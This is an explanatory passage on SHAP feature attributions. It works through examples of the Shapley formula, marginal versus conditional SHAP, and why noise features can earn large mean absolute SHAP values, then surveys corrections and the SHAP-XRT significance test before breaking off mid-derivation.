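# Testing whether SHAP feature attributions are statistically significant, and why large mean absolute SHAP values can mislead

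## What SHAP values and their averages measure

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a machine-learning model's prediction among its inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed it as a way to explain one prediction at a time, such as a bank model's high estimate of one applicant's risk of default. Users soon began to average SHAP values over many predictions and rank the inputs by the result. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, call SHAP by far the most widely used explanation method in science and describe how scientists use these averages to sort, select and interpret inputs. Testing whether an input's rank could be due to chance is hard, partly because researchers disagree about what the ranking should measure.

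### The model and its data

A trained model is a function that takes a row of numbers describing one case (a patient, a house, a day of bicycle rentals) and returns a prediction. The numbers in the row are the features, and the quantity to predict is the outcome. Training adjusts the function until its predictions are close to the known outcomes in a set of training rows.

Held-out data are additional rows with known outcomes that are not used in training. Joseph (2019), in *From interpretability to inference*, explains that analysts need them because each training row pulls the model's prediction for that row towards its outcome, which makes errors measured on training rows misleading. Joseph writes the outcome as an unknown function of some features plus irreducible noise. The analyst's table may also contain features that are not part of that function, and the analyst cannot tell from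 the table which ones they are. A feature that carries no information about the outcome is a noise feature.

### The Shapley formula

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In SHAP the features are the players and the prediction takes the place of the payoff. The calculation needs a value function, v(S), which gives the model's prediction when only the features in a set S are known. With d features in all, the SHAP value of feature j is

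φⱼ = Σ  |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!  ×  ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The difference at the end is the change in the prediction when feature j becomes known on top of S. The factorials are weights. There are d! orders in which the features could become known one at a time, and the weight of S is the share of those orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. So a SHAP value is the average jump in the prediction at the moment the feature becomes known, over all possible orders, which is also how Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, describe it.

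SHAP values can be calculated by hand for a model with two features. A made-up model predicts a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack from whether they smoke and whether they are over 60. It predicts 2% for a younger non-smoker, 4% for an older non-smoker, 6% for a younger smoker and 16% for an older smoker. The prediction to explain is the one for an older smoker. Values for features treated as unknown come from four other people: two younger non-smokers, an older non-smoker and an older smoker.

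With nothing known, the prediction is the average over the four people, (2 + 2 + 4 + 16) / 4 = 6. If only smoking is known, we treat all four as smokers and keep their ages the same, which gives (6 + 6 + 16 + 16) / 4 = 11. If only age is known, we treat all four as older and keep their smoking habits the same, which gives (4 + 4 + 4 + 16) / 4 = 7. With both known, the prediction is 16.

Now there are two orders to average over. When smoking comes first, it raises the prediction by 5, from 6 to 11, and age then adds another 5. When age comes first, it adds 1, and smoking then adds 9. The SHAP value of smoking is (5 + 9) / 2 = 7, and that of age is (5 + 1) / 2 = 3. The order matters because this model adds extra risk for the combination of smoking and age, and averaging splits that extra risk between the two.

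With 30 features, each SHAP value is an average over more than 500 million sets of features. General-purpose software therefore samples these sets, but Lundberg and colleagues found a fast exact method for models built from decision trees.

Shapley proved that his formula is the only division rule with four properties. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) states them as follows. Efficiency means the values add up to the full prediction minus the prediction with nothing known (in the example above, 7 + 3 = 16 − 6). Symmetry means two features get equal values if they add the same amount to every set of other features. The null player property means a feature gets zero if it adds nothing to any set. Linearity means the SHAP values for a weighted sum of two value functions are the same weighted sum of each function's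 SHAP values.

### Marginal and conditional SHAP

The proof applies to any value function, so it does not determine what "unknown" should mean. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that defining "unknown" is often the most consequential modelling choice in the procedure.

Marginal SHAP draws the unknown features regardless of the known ones. Its v(S) is the average prediction over artificial rows that take the features in S from the case being explained and the rest from another row, as in the worked example. Conditional SHAP draws the unknown features given the known ones, so its v(S) is the average prediction among cases that share the known values. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational".

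The conditional version gives different numbers in the example. The only smoker among the four people is over 60, so knowing that a person smokes is enough to give a prediction of 16. The average prediction for the two people over 60 is (4 + 16) / 2 = 10.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, nothing known | 6 | 6 |
| Prediction, smoking known | 11 | 16 |
| Prediction, age known | 7 | 10 |
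| Prediction, both known | 16 | 16 |
| SHAP value of smoking | 7 | 8 |
| SHAP value of age | 3 | 2 |

Smoking gains a point and age loses one because, in this group, if you know that someone smokes, you also know their age. Sarpong and Commey note that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent.

Each version has an awkward consequence. To find the marginal value for smoking alone, the model had to score two younger smokers, and the data contain no such people. With real data the artificial rows can be impossible ones. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, illustrate the trouble on the conditional side with American health-survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and left out body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave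 body mass index a value of zero. Conditional SHAP gave it a share of the credit, because it correlates with features that the model does use. (This is consistent with the null player property, which concerns v. Learning someone's body mass index does change the conditional v, even though the model never reads it.)

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose, and they support this with two experiments. For loan applicants who want a lower predicted risk, setting their top-ranked features to average values cut the predicted odds of default much more when the features were ranked by marginal SHAP than by conditional SHAP. But when they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40.

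Whitehouse and colleagues report that the marginal version has become dominant, both in research and in the most common software, so "SHAP" without a qualifier now usually means marginal SHAP. Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but they approximated these by assuming independent features, and under that assumption the conditional calculation becomes the marginal one.

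### Background data

The four people in the example are the background data, the rows that supply values for the unknown features. They also set the baseline, because SHAP values divide up the difference between a person's prediction and the average background prediction. If the background contains only the two younger non-smokers, that average drops from 6 to 2. The same model then gives the same older smoker SHAP values of 8 for smoking and 6 for age, so the value for age has doubled.

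Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, treat the background as part of what SHAP measures and tested its effect using 100 rows, a size common in SHAP tutorials. In one case from a German credit dataset, two runs on the same model and the same rejected applicant gave top-three lists with no feature in common. Background sampling may not fully explain this difference, because the software also sampled feature sets and the researchers could not fully control that. The manual for SHAP's tree explainer recommends 100 to 1,000 random background rows, and Hwang and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations became more stable as the background grew from 100 to 1,000 rows.

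The pool the rows come from seems to matter less. *RelShap* (2026) found a negligible difference between using the training rows and using the full dataset, as long as the two had similar distributions. This is compatible with the credit example, since two small samples from the same pool can still differ a good deal.

### From single values to an average

For a linear model, marginal SHAP reduces to something very simple. Write the model as f(x) = b + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, and let μⱼ be the mean of feature j in the background data. While feature j is unknown it contributes βⱼμⱼ to the average prediction, and once known it contributes βⱼxⱼ. The jump is the same whichever other features are known, so averaging over orders changes nothing:

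φⱼ = βⱼ (xⱼ − μⱼ)

In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its slope times its distance from its mean. Lundberg and Lee derived this for independent features, and Chen and colleagues give the same formula for marginal SHAP whether or not the features are independent. In one of their examples, the model is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ and every feature has mean zero, so the marginal SHAP values at the point (1, 1, 1) are 1, 2 and 3. Conditional SHAP gives the same values when the features are independent, but it splits credit among features that are correlated.

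To get one score per feature for the whole model, users compute SHAP values for many rows and average their absolute values, which gives the mean absolute SHAP value. Whitehouse and colleagues name the mean squared SHAP value as the other common choice. In an average of the raw values, positive and negative contributions tend to cancel. In a linear model they cancel completely over the background data, whatever the slope.

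In the linear case, mean absolute SHAP is the absolute slope times the feature's average distance from its mean. For a standard normal feature (mean 0, standard deviation 1), that average distance is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so a slope of 0.5 gives a mean absolute SHAP of about 0.40.

The score therefore depends on both how strongly the model responds to a feature and how much the feature varies. For example, a yes-or-no flag that is "yes" for 1% of rows and has a slope of 10 gets a SHAP value of 9.9 in flagged rows and −0.1 in all others, so its average absolute value is about 0.20. A standard normal feature with a slope of 0.25 gets about the same score.

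### The bar chart and the beeswarm plot

SLDS LMU's *Global SHAP*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, builds two plots from a table of SHAP values with one row per observation and one column per feature. One is a bar chart, in which each feature's bar shows the average absolute value in its column, with the longest bar at the top. In the slides' model of daily bicycle rentals, temperature and year have by far the longest bars. The length is in units of the model's output, which are not always the units a reader expects. For a yes-or-no outcome, the popular tree software XGBoost gives SHAP values in log-odds by default, so a bar of 0.5 does not mean 50 percentage points. According to SHAP's *bar plot*, a page of the software's documentation, the chart shows at most ten bars unless the user asks for more.

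A bar doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered predictions, or whether it changed many predictions a little or a few a lot. The beeswarm plot keeps the individual values. Each feature has a horizontal strip with one dot for every row of data. A dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows how low or high the feature's value is. Dots that would overlap stack up, so the strip is thicker where SHAP values are more common. In the bicycle model, the dots for high humidity stretch far to the left, meaning much lower predicted rentals, while those for low humidity sit only slightly to the right of zero.

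Lundberg and colleagues put the two plots side by side for a model of death risk trained on data from 14,407 Americans. Several medical measurements had short bars but long tails of dots to the right, because they made little difference to most people's predicted risk and a very large difference to a few people's. According to SHAP's *beeswarm plot* page, the strips are sorted by mean absolute SHAP by default, so such features do not rise to the top. Users can sort by the largest absolute value instead.

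### The vocabulary of testing

Neither plot comes with a benchmark for how long a bar chance alone could produce. Supplying one is the job of a statistical test.

A test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that the data may lead us to reject. For a feature, this is some version of "this feature does not matter". The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and 100 tosses give 61 heads. A fair coin gives a count at least that far from 50, in either direction, about 3.5% of the time, so the p-value is 0.035. This is not the probability that the coin is fair, which would also depend on how common biased coins are.

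Many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. The false positive rate is how often a test rejects a true null hypothesis. A valid test with that cut-off keeps the rate at 5% or less, so an analyst who tests 100 noise features can expect up to five to appear significant.

Power is how often a test rejects a null hypothesis that is false. It depends on the size of the real effect and the amount of data. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a test using 100 tosses will detect the bias in only about 46% of attempts, while one using 1,000 tosses will almost always detect it. Failing a test with low power is therefore poor evidence that a feature is noise, and with enough data even a tiny effect will be statistically significant.

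### Where the outcome enters

The SHAP formula uses the model, the row to explain and the background rows, but not the outcome, even when the rows come from held-out data. The 7 and the 3 would therefore be the same whether or not the older smoker went on to have a heart attack. Outcomes influence SHAP values only through their effect on the model during training.

SHAP's tree explainer can explain a prediction without outcome labels. It accepts them as an optional input for users who want to divide up the model's loss, meaning its prediction error, instead of its prediction. The Munich slides make the same point by comparing Shapley values with permutation feature importance, which measures how much worse a model predicts after someone shuffles one feature's values. Permutation importance requires the outcome, so mlr3book's *Model Interpretation* advises computing it on an independent test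 set. Shapley values require no estimate of how well the model performs.

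## How a feature without signal gets a large mean absolute SHAP value

The SHAP formula does not include the outcome, so a feature's bar is the same length whether the model learned a real pattern or fitted a coincidence in its training rows. A linear model with four features shows what can go wrong, and readers can check every number in it by hand.

### Four features

Suppose an outcome follows this rule:

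outcome = 1.0·A + 0·B + 0.1·C + 0.2·D + noise

The four features are independent and standard normal, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. B is a noise feature. An analyst who doesn't know any of this fits a linear model and gets slopes of 0.9, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. With 50 training rows, a fitted slope typically differs from the true slope by about 0.3, so errors of this size are ordinary.

Each feature's mean absolute SHAP is again 0.80 times its fitted slope. The true slope plays no part.

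We can measure how useful a feature is by replacing it with its mean in the fitted model, keeping everything else fixed, and computing the squared error on new rows. The features are independent, so their contributions to the average squared error add up. If θ is the true slope and β is the fitted one, the model's error originally includes (θ − β) times the feature, which contributes (θ − β)². After the replacement, the model omits the feature's whole effect, which contributes θ². The replacement therefore changes the average squared error by θ² − (θ − β)².

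| Feature | True slope | Fitted slope | Mean absolute SHAP | Change in squared error when the mean replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.72 | +0.99 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.24 | −0.09 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | +0.04 |

The SHAP ranking is A, C, B, D. D comes last even though it is the second most useful feature, and C and B rank above it even though they make the predictions worse. An analyst who prunes the model from the bottom of the chart would remove D first, which would raise the avoidable squared error (the part beyond the noise) from 0.19 to 0.23. Removing B and C instead would cut it to 0.02.

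C carries signal and its fitted slope has the right sign, but it hurts predictions because the slope is four times too steep. The change equals β(2θ − β), where β is the fitted slope and θ is the true slope, so a feature in this kind of model hurts predictions when its fitted slope has the wrong sign or is more than twice the true slope.

The analyst would probably not notice any of this from the model's accuracy. The model's squared error is 4.19, compared with 4.02 for the version without B and C, and noise contributes 4 to each. Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, calls this kind of problem "interpretational overfitting", in which uninformative features often reduce accuracy only slightly but can badly mislead anyone reading the explanations.

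### What a wide strip shows

B would look like a good feature on a beeswarm plot. About 95% of its dots would lie between −0.59 and +0.59, against −0.39 and +0.39 for D. The colours would run smoothly from low values of B on the left to high values on the right, as they do for any feature with a positive slope. *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), a methods paper, gives the common reading of such a plot, which is that a feature with a wider range of SHAP values has higher relative importance. That is right if importance means how far the feature moves the model's output, because B does move it further than D does.

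The symmetry of B's strip doesn't indicate whether B has signal, either. B's values are spread evenly around their mean and the slope is constant, so B raises the prediction for half the rows and lowers it for the other half. A's strip is symmetric for the same reason.

The difference between A and B appears only when we compare their SHAP values with the outcomes. When A's SHAP value is positive, the outcome is more likely to be above average. At the noise level in this example, the sign of A's SHAP value matches the direction of the outcome in about 65% of rows. The match rate is 53% for D, 51% for C, and exactly 50% for B, which is chance level. A Shapley regression tests for this relation by regressing the outcome on the SHAP values. The model gets C's direction right but overestimates its slope, so a correct direction doesn't guarantee accurate predictions.

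### Why signed SHAP values average zero

If the explained rows and the background data come from the same distribution, the signed SHAP values of every feature average to zero, whether or not the feature carries signal. Their average therefore can't be used to identify noise features.

Under conditional SHAP, the value function v(S) for a given row is the average prediction over all cases that share the row's values for the features in S. Averaging v(S) over all rows gives the overall mean prediction for every S, because it averages the group averages, with each group weighted by its size.

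Marginal SHAP instead averages predictions over artificial rows. When the features are independent, these rows have the same distribution as real ones, so their average prediction is again the overall mean for every S.

The SHAP value of feature j is a weighted sum of differences v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S). Both terms average to the mean prediction, so each difference averages zero, and so does the weighted sum.

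When features are correlated, the artificial rows can differ from real ones, so one step of the marginal argument fails. The averages are still zero, but for a different reason. The average of v(S) over all pairs of explained and background rows equals the average of v for the set of features outside S, because swapping the two rows in each pair turns one average into the other. So the average jump when feature j joins S is the negative of the average jump when j joins the other features outside S. The Shapley formula gives these two jumps equal weight, so they cancel.

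The heart-attack example, in which smoking and age are related, shows this. Averaged over the four people, the marginal value function gives 6 with neither feature known, 5 with only one known, and 6 with both known. Learning about smoking changes the average by −1 if it comes first and by +1 if it comes second. The individual SHAP values are −2, −2, −3 and 7 for smoking and −2, −2, 1 and 3 for age, and each set sums to zero.

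### Two tests that cannot find noise features

Testing the signed mean against zero is therefore uninformative about a feature's importance. The usual test statistic is the average SHAP value divided by its standard error. In a linear model, both are proportional to the fitted slope, so the slope's size cancels, and the statistic measures how far the feature's average in the explained rows is from its average in the background rows. A and B get the same kind of result, and the model and the outcome affect it only through the slope's sign. A significant result probably means that the explained rows differ from the background rows, which might be worth knowing for other reasons.

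Testing the mean absolute SHAP against zero fails in the opposite way. Absolute values are never negative, so their average is above zero whenever the model uses the feature. With 100 explained rows, B's mean absolute SHAP is 0.24 with a standard error of 0.018, so it is about 13 standard errors from zero. But so are those of A, C and D, because the slope scales both the mean and its standard error and again cancels. A feature with a fitted slope of 0.001 would be just as significant. The test rejects only the null hypothesis that the model ignores the feature, which one can check by looking at the slope.

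### Training rows and held-out rows

B does help on the training rows, because rows with high values of B happened to have slightly higher outcomes, and the slopes were fitted to minimise squared error on those rows. Suppose the features are uncorrelated within the training rows and have variance 1 there. Replacing a feature by its mean then raises the training error by the square of its fitted slope, which is 0.81 for A, 0.09 for B, 0.16 for C and 0.04 for D. The SHAP ranking has the same order, so in this simple setting mean absolute SHAP ranks the features by how much they help on the training rows.

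A common precaution is to compute SHAP values on held-out rows. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) reserves a separate set of rows to avoid inflating the scores of features the model has memorised. This doesn't help in the linear example, because B's slope is 0.3 on any rows, so its mean absolute SHAP value on new rows is still 0.24.

Some researchers deliberately compute SHAP values on training rows. *OTCliM* (2024), which predicts optical turbulence in the atmosphere, gives two reasons for this. It argues that SHAP values are informative about the real outcome only where predictions are close to it, which is usually on training rows, and that in practice the final model often uses all the available data, leaving no other rows to explain. The second reason is a real constraint, but the first is weaker because overfitting causes part of the closeness on training rows.

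Using held-out rows instead of training rows makes a clearer difference when the score depends on the outcome. *LLpowershap* (2024), a feature selection method, applies the Shapley formula to the model's loss. In its simulations, noise features scored roughly 1.5 to 4 times as high on training rows as on held-out rows, while informative features showed no such gap.

### Features with many distinct values

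Models built from decision trees can also make noise features look important because of how they split the data. A decision tree makes predictions by repeatedly splitting the rows into two groups, for example by whether a passenger is over 40. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each trained on a random sample of the rows. At every split, the algorithm tries the possible cut points of several features and keeps the one that makes the outcomes within each group most alike. A yes-or-no feature has one possible cut point, while a continuous feature with 120 different values has 119. If both are noise, the best of 119 chance results will usually look better than a single one, so the trees split more often on noise features with many values than on those with few.

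Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, analysed this for an older score called impurity importance, which credits each feature with the improvement its splits achieve on the training rows. They proved that the expected total importance of the noise features is at most a constant times

(maximum depth) × log(rows × features) / (minimum leaf size)

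where a leaf is a final group of training rows that the tree no longer splits. Deep trees with small leaves therefore leave the most room for noise. If the features have only a limited number of categories, the number of rows drops out of the logarithm and the bound gets tighter. There is also an extreme case: if every feature is noise and the tree keeps splitting until all outcomes within each leaf are equal, the noise features' importances add up to the entire variance of the outcome.

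That theory does not cover SHAP, but Li and colleagues included SHAP in their simulations. They generated 1,000 rows with 50 independent features, where the first feature had 2 possible values, the second had 3, and so on up to 51. Five features, chosen at random from the first ten, affected a yes-or-no outcome. They measured how often a relevant feature scored higher than a noise feature. This is the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP's AUC was 0.55 with deep trees and 0.68 with shallow ones. With a numerical outcome and very strong noise, it was 0.33 and 0.46 respectively, so noise features usually outranked relevant ones. Impurity importance did worse than SHAP in all four cases.

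This design is hard because the relevant features always have few values. Li and colleagues also used real measurements of 80 biomolecules at 3,912 places in the fruit fly genome. They shuffled the noise features and simulated the outcome from five of the others. SHAP then scored between 0.82 and 0.97.

Loecher's 2023 paper tests a smaller case with 120 rows. One feature is continuous and the others have 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. When none of them affected the outcome, random forests still gave higher mean absolute SHAP values to the continuous feature and to those with many categories. The ranking was also distorted when only the two-category feature mattered, shifting the probability of a "yes" from 35% to 65%. In a similar simulation in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023), SHAP did identify the informative feature,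 and impurity importance was the only method that failed to. SHAP seems to have this bias, but to a lesser degree than impurity importance, and how much it distorts a ranking depends on the strength of the signal and the settings of the forest. Ayad (2025) observes more generally that feature-importance scores often overestimate continuous features and sometimes assign importance to random ones.

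The best-known example is in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), where Loecher trained a random forest to predict *Titanic* passengers' survival from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID, which is just a row number. The ID got a sizeable mean absolute SHAP value. In the 2023 paper, Loecher shuffled the IDs and found that the spread of their SHAP values barely changed, so a hidden pattern in the numbering is an unlikely explanation. For passenger 42, the ID had the second-largest SHAP value of the four features, and ticket class had the smallest.

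### Corrections for random forests

Each tree in a random forest leaves out some of the rows, and these out-of-bag rows can serve as held-out data for that tree. In the 50-feature design, Loecher reports an AUC of 0.56 for SHAP values from the rows each tree was trained on, 0.73 for those from out-of-bag rows, and 0.66 for the usual mixture of the two. So the choice of rows matters here, unlike in a linear model. However, using out-of-bag rows was not enough to remove the passenger ID from the *Titanic* ranking.

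Multiplying each out-of-bag SHAP value by the passenger's outcome (1 for survival, 0 for death) before averaging did remove it. This works because, when a feature's SHAP values average zero, the average of these products is the covariance between SHAP value and outcome, so the score measures whether the two move together. Li and colleagues had already shown that impurity importance is a similar covariance, between a simpler tree-based contribution and the outcome. The weakness of impurity importance is that it uses the training rows, where even a noise feature's contributions match the outcomes they were fitted to.

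In the four-feature example, this covariance is 0.90 for A, 0 for B, and 0.04 for both C and D. It shows that B has no signal, but it doesn't distinguish D from C, which does harm despite being aligned with the outcome.

Loecher later proposed a correction that keeps a separate explanation for each row. The steps are as follows:

1. Split the data in two and train one forest on each half.
2. Compute SHAP values for the second half with both forests. The forest trained on that half gives the "in" values, and the other forest gives the "out" values.
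3. For each feature, regress the out values on the in values.
4. Multiply the feature's in values by the slope of that regression.

Shrinking keeps patterns that both forests learned independently and pulls patterns that only one forest learned towards zero. In a simulation with 240 rows and one informative feature, the in values explained 91% of the variance of the out values for that feature and at most 5% for each of the four noise features. In the 50-feature design, shrinking raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.89.

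Loecher describes the method as suitable for any kind of model, but the diagnostic in step 3 depends on forests fitting noise in irregular ways. In a linear model, both sets of SHAP values are multiples of the same feature values, so they correlate perfectly even for pure noise. Only the slope could show that B is noise, and with one split of the data that slope is a ratio of two chance results.

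Even for forests, a later test did not reproduce the gain. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reran the 50-feature design with 2,000 rows and five repetitions. Ordinary SHAP scored 0.82, shrunk SHAP 0.79, and out-of-bag SHAP 0.85. In Loecher's test, ordinary SHAP had scored 0.66, and the settings may explain the difference. Loecher grew trees down to single-row leaves and mixed training rows with out-of-bag rows, whereas the general protocol of Zhu and colleagues calls for at least 5 rows per leaf and explains held-out rows. If so, more cautious settings could have provided much of the correction's benefit.

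Zhu and colleagues' own method estimates how far a SHAP value could move if a few extra rows with unknown outcomes landed in the leaves of the trees. A leaf with 5 training rows, all of them "yes", predicts 100%. If two unknown rows join it, the true share could be from 71% (5/7) to 100%. The prediction of a leaf with 500 rows would hardly change. The method puts these ranges through the SHAP formula to get an interval for each SHAP value, then scores a feature by the smallest absolute value in each interval, averaged over rows. Noise features with many distinct values tend to create small leaves, so their scores should fall the most. But the AUC was 0.83, almost the same as for ordinary SHAP.

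For forests, wider intervals tended to go with SHAP values that varied more when the researchers retrained on resampled data, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.92 on four datasets. The intervals therefore seem more useful as a quick guide to instability than as a filter for noise. Zhu and colleagues say that the score does not test whether a feature's contribution carries over to unseen rows.

Loecher notes, however, that the preference for many-valued features is a bias only if the goal is to learn which features matter for the real outcome. A large score for the passenger ID is correct as a description of how the forest arrives at its predictions, because the forest does use the ID.

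### Thousands of noise features in a neural network

Noise features can also disturb the ranking of the real ones. Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, using 60 samples of human lung cells, half of them infected with influenza. They trained neural networks to predict infection from proteins and metabolites (small molecules involved in metabolism), with a separate branch for each type of data. They added between 100 and 4,000 random features to the metabolite data, trained ten networks for each number of added features, and compared the SHAP ranking of the real features with the ranking from networks without added noise.

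Agreement between the rankings stayed fairly high but fell steadily as the noise grew. The top metabolites also fell in the joint ranking relative to the proteins. In one setup with fixed layer sizes, the networks' test accuracy stayed close to perfect while the ranking changed, so the change could not be detected from accuracy.

When the protein branch started small, enlarging the metabolite branch to fit the extra inputs and shrinking the protein branch kept the ranking more stable, but test accuracy fell. When the protein branch started large, the same adjustment made the ranking less stable than leaving the sizes alone. Claborne and colleagues speculate that overfitting is responsible, since more noise features give a network more chance correlations to fit. Rankings also varied considerably between networks that differed only in the randomness of training, with some metabolites ranging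 from the top 1% to the middle of the list.

### From real datasets to a model that predicts almost nothing

Simulations with planted noise do not show how often this happens in practice. *Data-driven advice for interpreting local and global model predictions in bioinformatics problems* (Loecher and Wu, 2021) offers some evidence from 164 public classification datasets. Loecher and Wu drew random subsets of each dataset's features, retrained the model on every subset, and checked whether subsets with a higher total SHAP score had a lower prediction error. In a few datasets, subsets with higher scores predicted worse, and Loecher and Wu suspect overfitting there too. The small number of such datasets suggests that SHAP magnitude usually carries some information about predictive value, but the test compares whole subsets and could easily miss a single noise feature ranked near the top.

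The ranking is least trustworthy when the model predicts badly. *Significance testing of machine learning features*, a post on the neuroscience forum NeuroStars, describes a researcher's model that used MRI features to predict disease severity and explained only about 1.5% of its variation (an R-squared of about 0.015). SHAP still ranked the features, and the researcher could not tell which of them, if any, predicted symptoms. Because the SHAP values for each prediction add up to its difference from the average prediction, any model whose predictions vary will produce a ranking. In the four-feature example, all four bars would keep their lengths even if every true slope were zero.

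## The case for ranking features by SHAP magnitude

Ranking a noise feature highly is a mistake only if the reader wants the ranking to describe the outcome. Lundberg and Lee designed SHAP to describe the model. If the ranking is read that way, B belongs above D in the four-feature example.

### Explaining the model

SHAP values and the baseline add up to the model's prediction (the efficiency property), whether or not that prediction is right. Lundberg and Lee also require consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to a prediction as before, whichever other features are known, the feature's SHAP value for that prediction must not decrease.

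Consistency is a good reason to give credit to noise features. If a coincidence in the training rows raises B's slope from 0 to 0.3, the model's predictions depend on B, and B's SHAP values move away from zero. A score that stayed at zero because B is noise would hide this change. Lundberg and colleagues found that an older method for decision trees lacks consistency, so its score for a feature can drop when the model changes to rely on it more.

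They also compared SHAP with human judgement. They gave 33 people simple rules for a "sickness score" and asked them to divide the score among fever, cough and headache. Headache never affected the score. SHAP agreed with the consensus answer in all 12 cases, and the older method differed in several. The exercise involved no outcome, so it did not test whether the score tracked real sickness.

The practical argument is that models affect people even when they are wrong. If a lender's model has overfitted a noise feature and rejects an applicant because of it, that feature is still the reason the applicant lost the loan. Chen and colleagues conclude that being true to the model is the best choice for most uses of explainable AI, which favors marginal SHAP. An auditor looking for discrimination may also want conditional SHAP. Chen and colleagues point out that a model can depend on a sensitive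 feature its developers left out, through correlated features, and conditional SHAP can expose this.

SHAP values can also be computed before outcomes are known. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn which borrowers default. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) proposes two checks for that period. One check trains a second model to predict people's social group from the attributions for the original model's predictions about them. If the second model does better than chance, the original model treats the groups differently. The other check compares attributions on the training data with attributions on new data to detect changes in the model's behavior.

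The case for using SHAP rankings to debug models is more mixed. In *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, Hall (2018) simulated a yes-or-no outcome from four features, added eight noise features and flipped about 15% of the labels. The noise features had little effect on the trained model on average, but at the median prediction one of them had a larger SHAP value than one of the four real features. Hall took this as a likely sign that the model over-emphasised the noise feature in that region. Hall could draw this conclusion because the simulation fixed which features were noise. With real data, someone debugging a model would need an outside reason to suspect a feature, as with the passenger ID in the *Titanic* data.

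Lundberg and colleagues' debugging example uses outcomes. They trained a model on a year of hospital records to predict how long procedures would take, then swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the later records. The model's overall error didn't reveal the swap, but the share of the error attributed to one of the rooms changed sharply. They computed that share by applying the Shapley formula to the model's loss. The example therefore supports using Shapley values to explain a model's errors, but it doesn't show that ranking features by their effect on predictions would have found the problem.

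### A test of the model's response

An auditor who accepts this view still has to decide which SHAP values are large enough to report. In *SHAP-XRT*, Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022) give the example of a patient whose SHAP values are 0.30 for age, 0.15 for blood pressure, 0.35 for weight and 0.20 for height. Reporting only weight may leave out too much, while listing all four features gives the doctor little guidance. They connect SHAP values to a hypothesis test called the SHAPley EXplanation Randomization Test (SHAP-XRT).

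The test applies to a fixed model f that predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and to one case x. The analyst picks a feature j and a set C of other features. Let X̃_C be a random row that keeps the case's values for the features in C and draws the rest from their distribution given those values. The null hypothesis is

f(X̃_{C ∪ {j}}) has the same distribution as f(X̃_C)

In other words, once the features in C are known, fixing feature j at the case's value makes no difference to the distribution of the model's predictions. The test has four steps:

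1. Draw L rows that keep the case's values for C and for feature j. Compute the model's predictions and summarise them in one number t, such as their mean.
2. Draw L rows that keep only the values for C, and summarise the predictions in the same way.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are K of these null statistics.
4. Count the null statistics that are at least as large as t, add 1, and divide by K + 1. The result is the p-value.

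If the null hypothesis is true, t comes from the same distribution as the K null statistics, so it is no more likely to be the largest than any of them. The chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is then at most 5%. The test is one-sided and detects features that raise the prediction. To detect features that lower it, the analyst runs the test on 1 − f.

Suppose we test smoking for the older smoker in the heart-attack example, with C empty and the four people as the whole population. Every row that keeps "smoker" gets a prediction of 16%, while a row that keeps nothing gets 16% a quarter of the time. With K = 99 and one row per statistic, the expected p-value is 0.26. If each statistic is instead the mean of ten rows, a null statistic reaches 16% only if all ten rows are the older smoker, which happens about once in a million draws, so the p-value is 0.01.

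The model and the people were the same in both calculations. Because the rows are simulated, an analyst can get a smaller p-value by generating more of them. Teneggi and colleagues show that with the mean as the summary and unlimited rows, any positive contribution, however small, gets the lowest possible p-value, 1/(K + 1). A small p-value therefore shows that the model's predictions respond to the feature, but not that the response is large.

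The null hypothesis is about the model's output at one input, not the outcome. If the model has overfitted a noise feature, this null hypothesis is false, and rejecting it is correct. Teneggi and colleagues based their procedure on tests of conditional independence from the outcome, which have a different null hypothesis.

### From SHAP values to p-values

The link to SHAP comes from the contribution γ = v(C ∪ {j}) − v(C), which is one of the differences in the Shapley formula. Here v is the conditional value function. With one row per statistic, Teneggi and colleagues prove that

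expected p-value ≤ 1 − γ K/(K + 1)

and, if γ is negative,

expected p-value ≥ (1 + Kγ²)/(K + 1)

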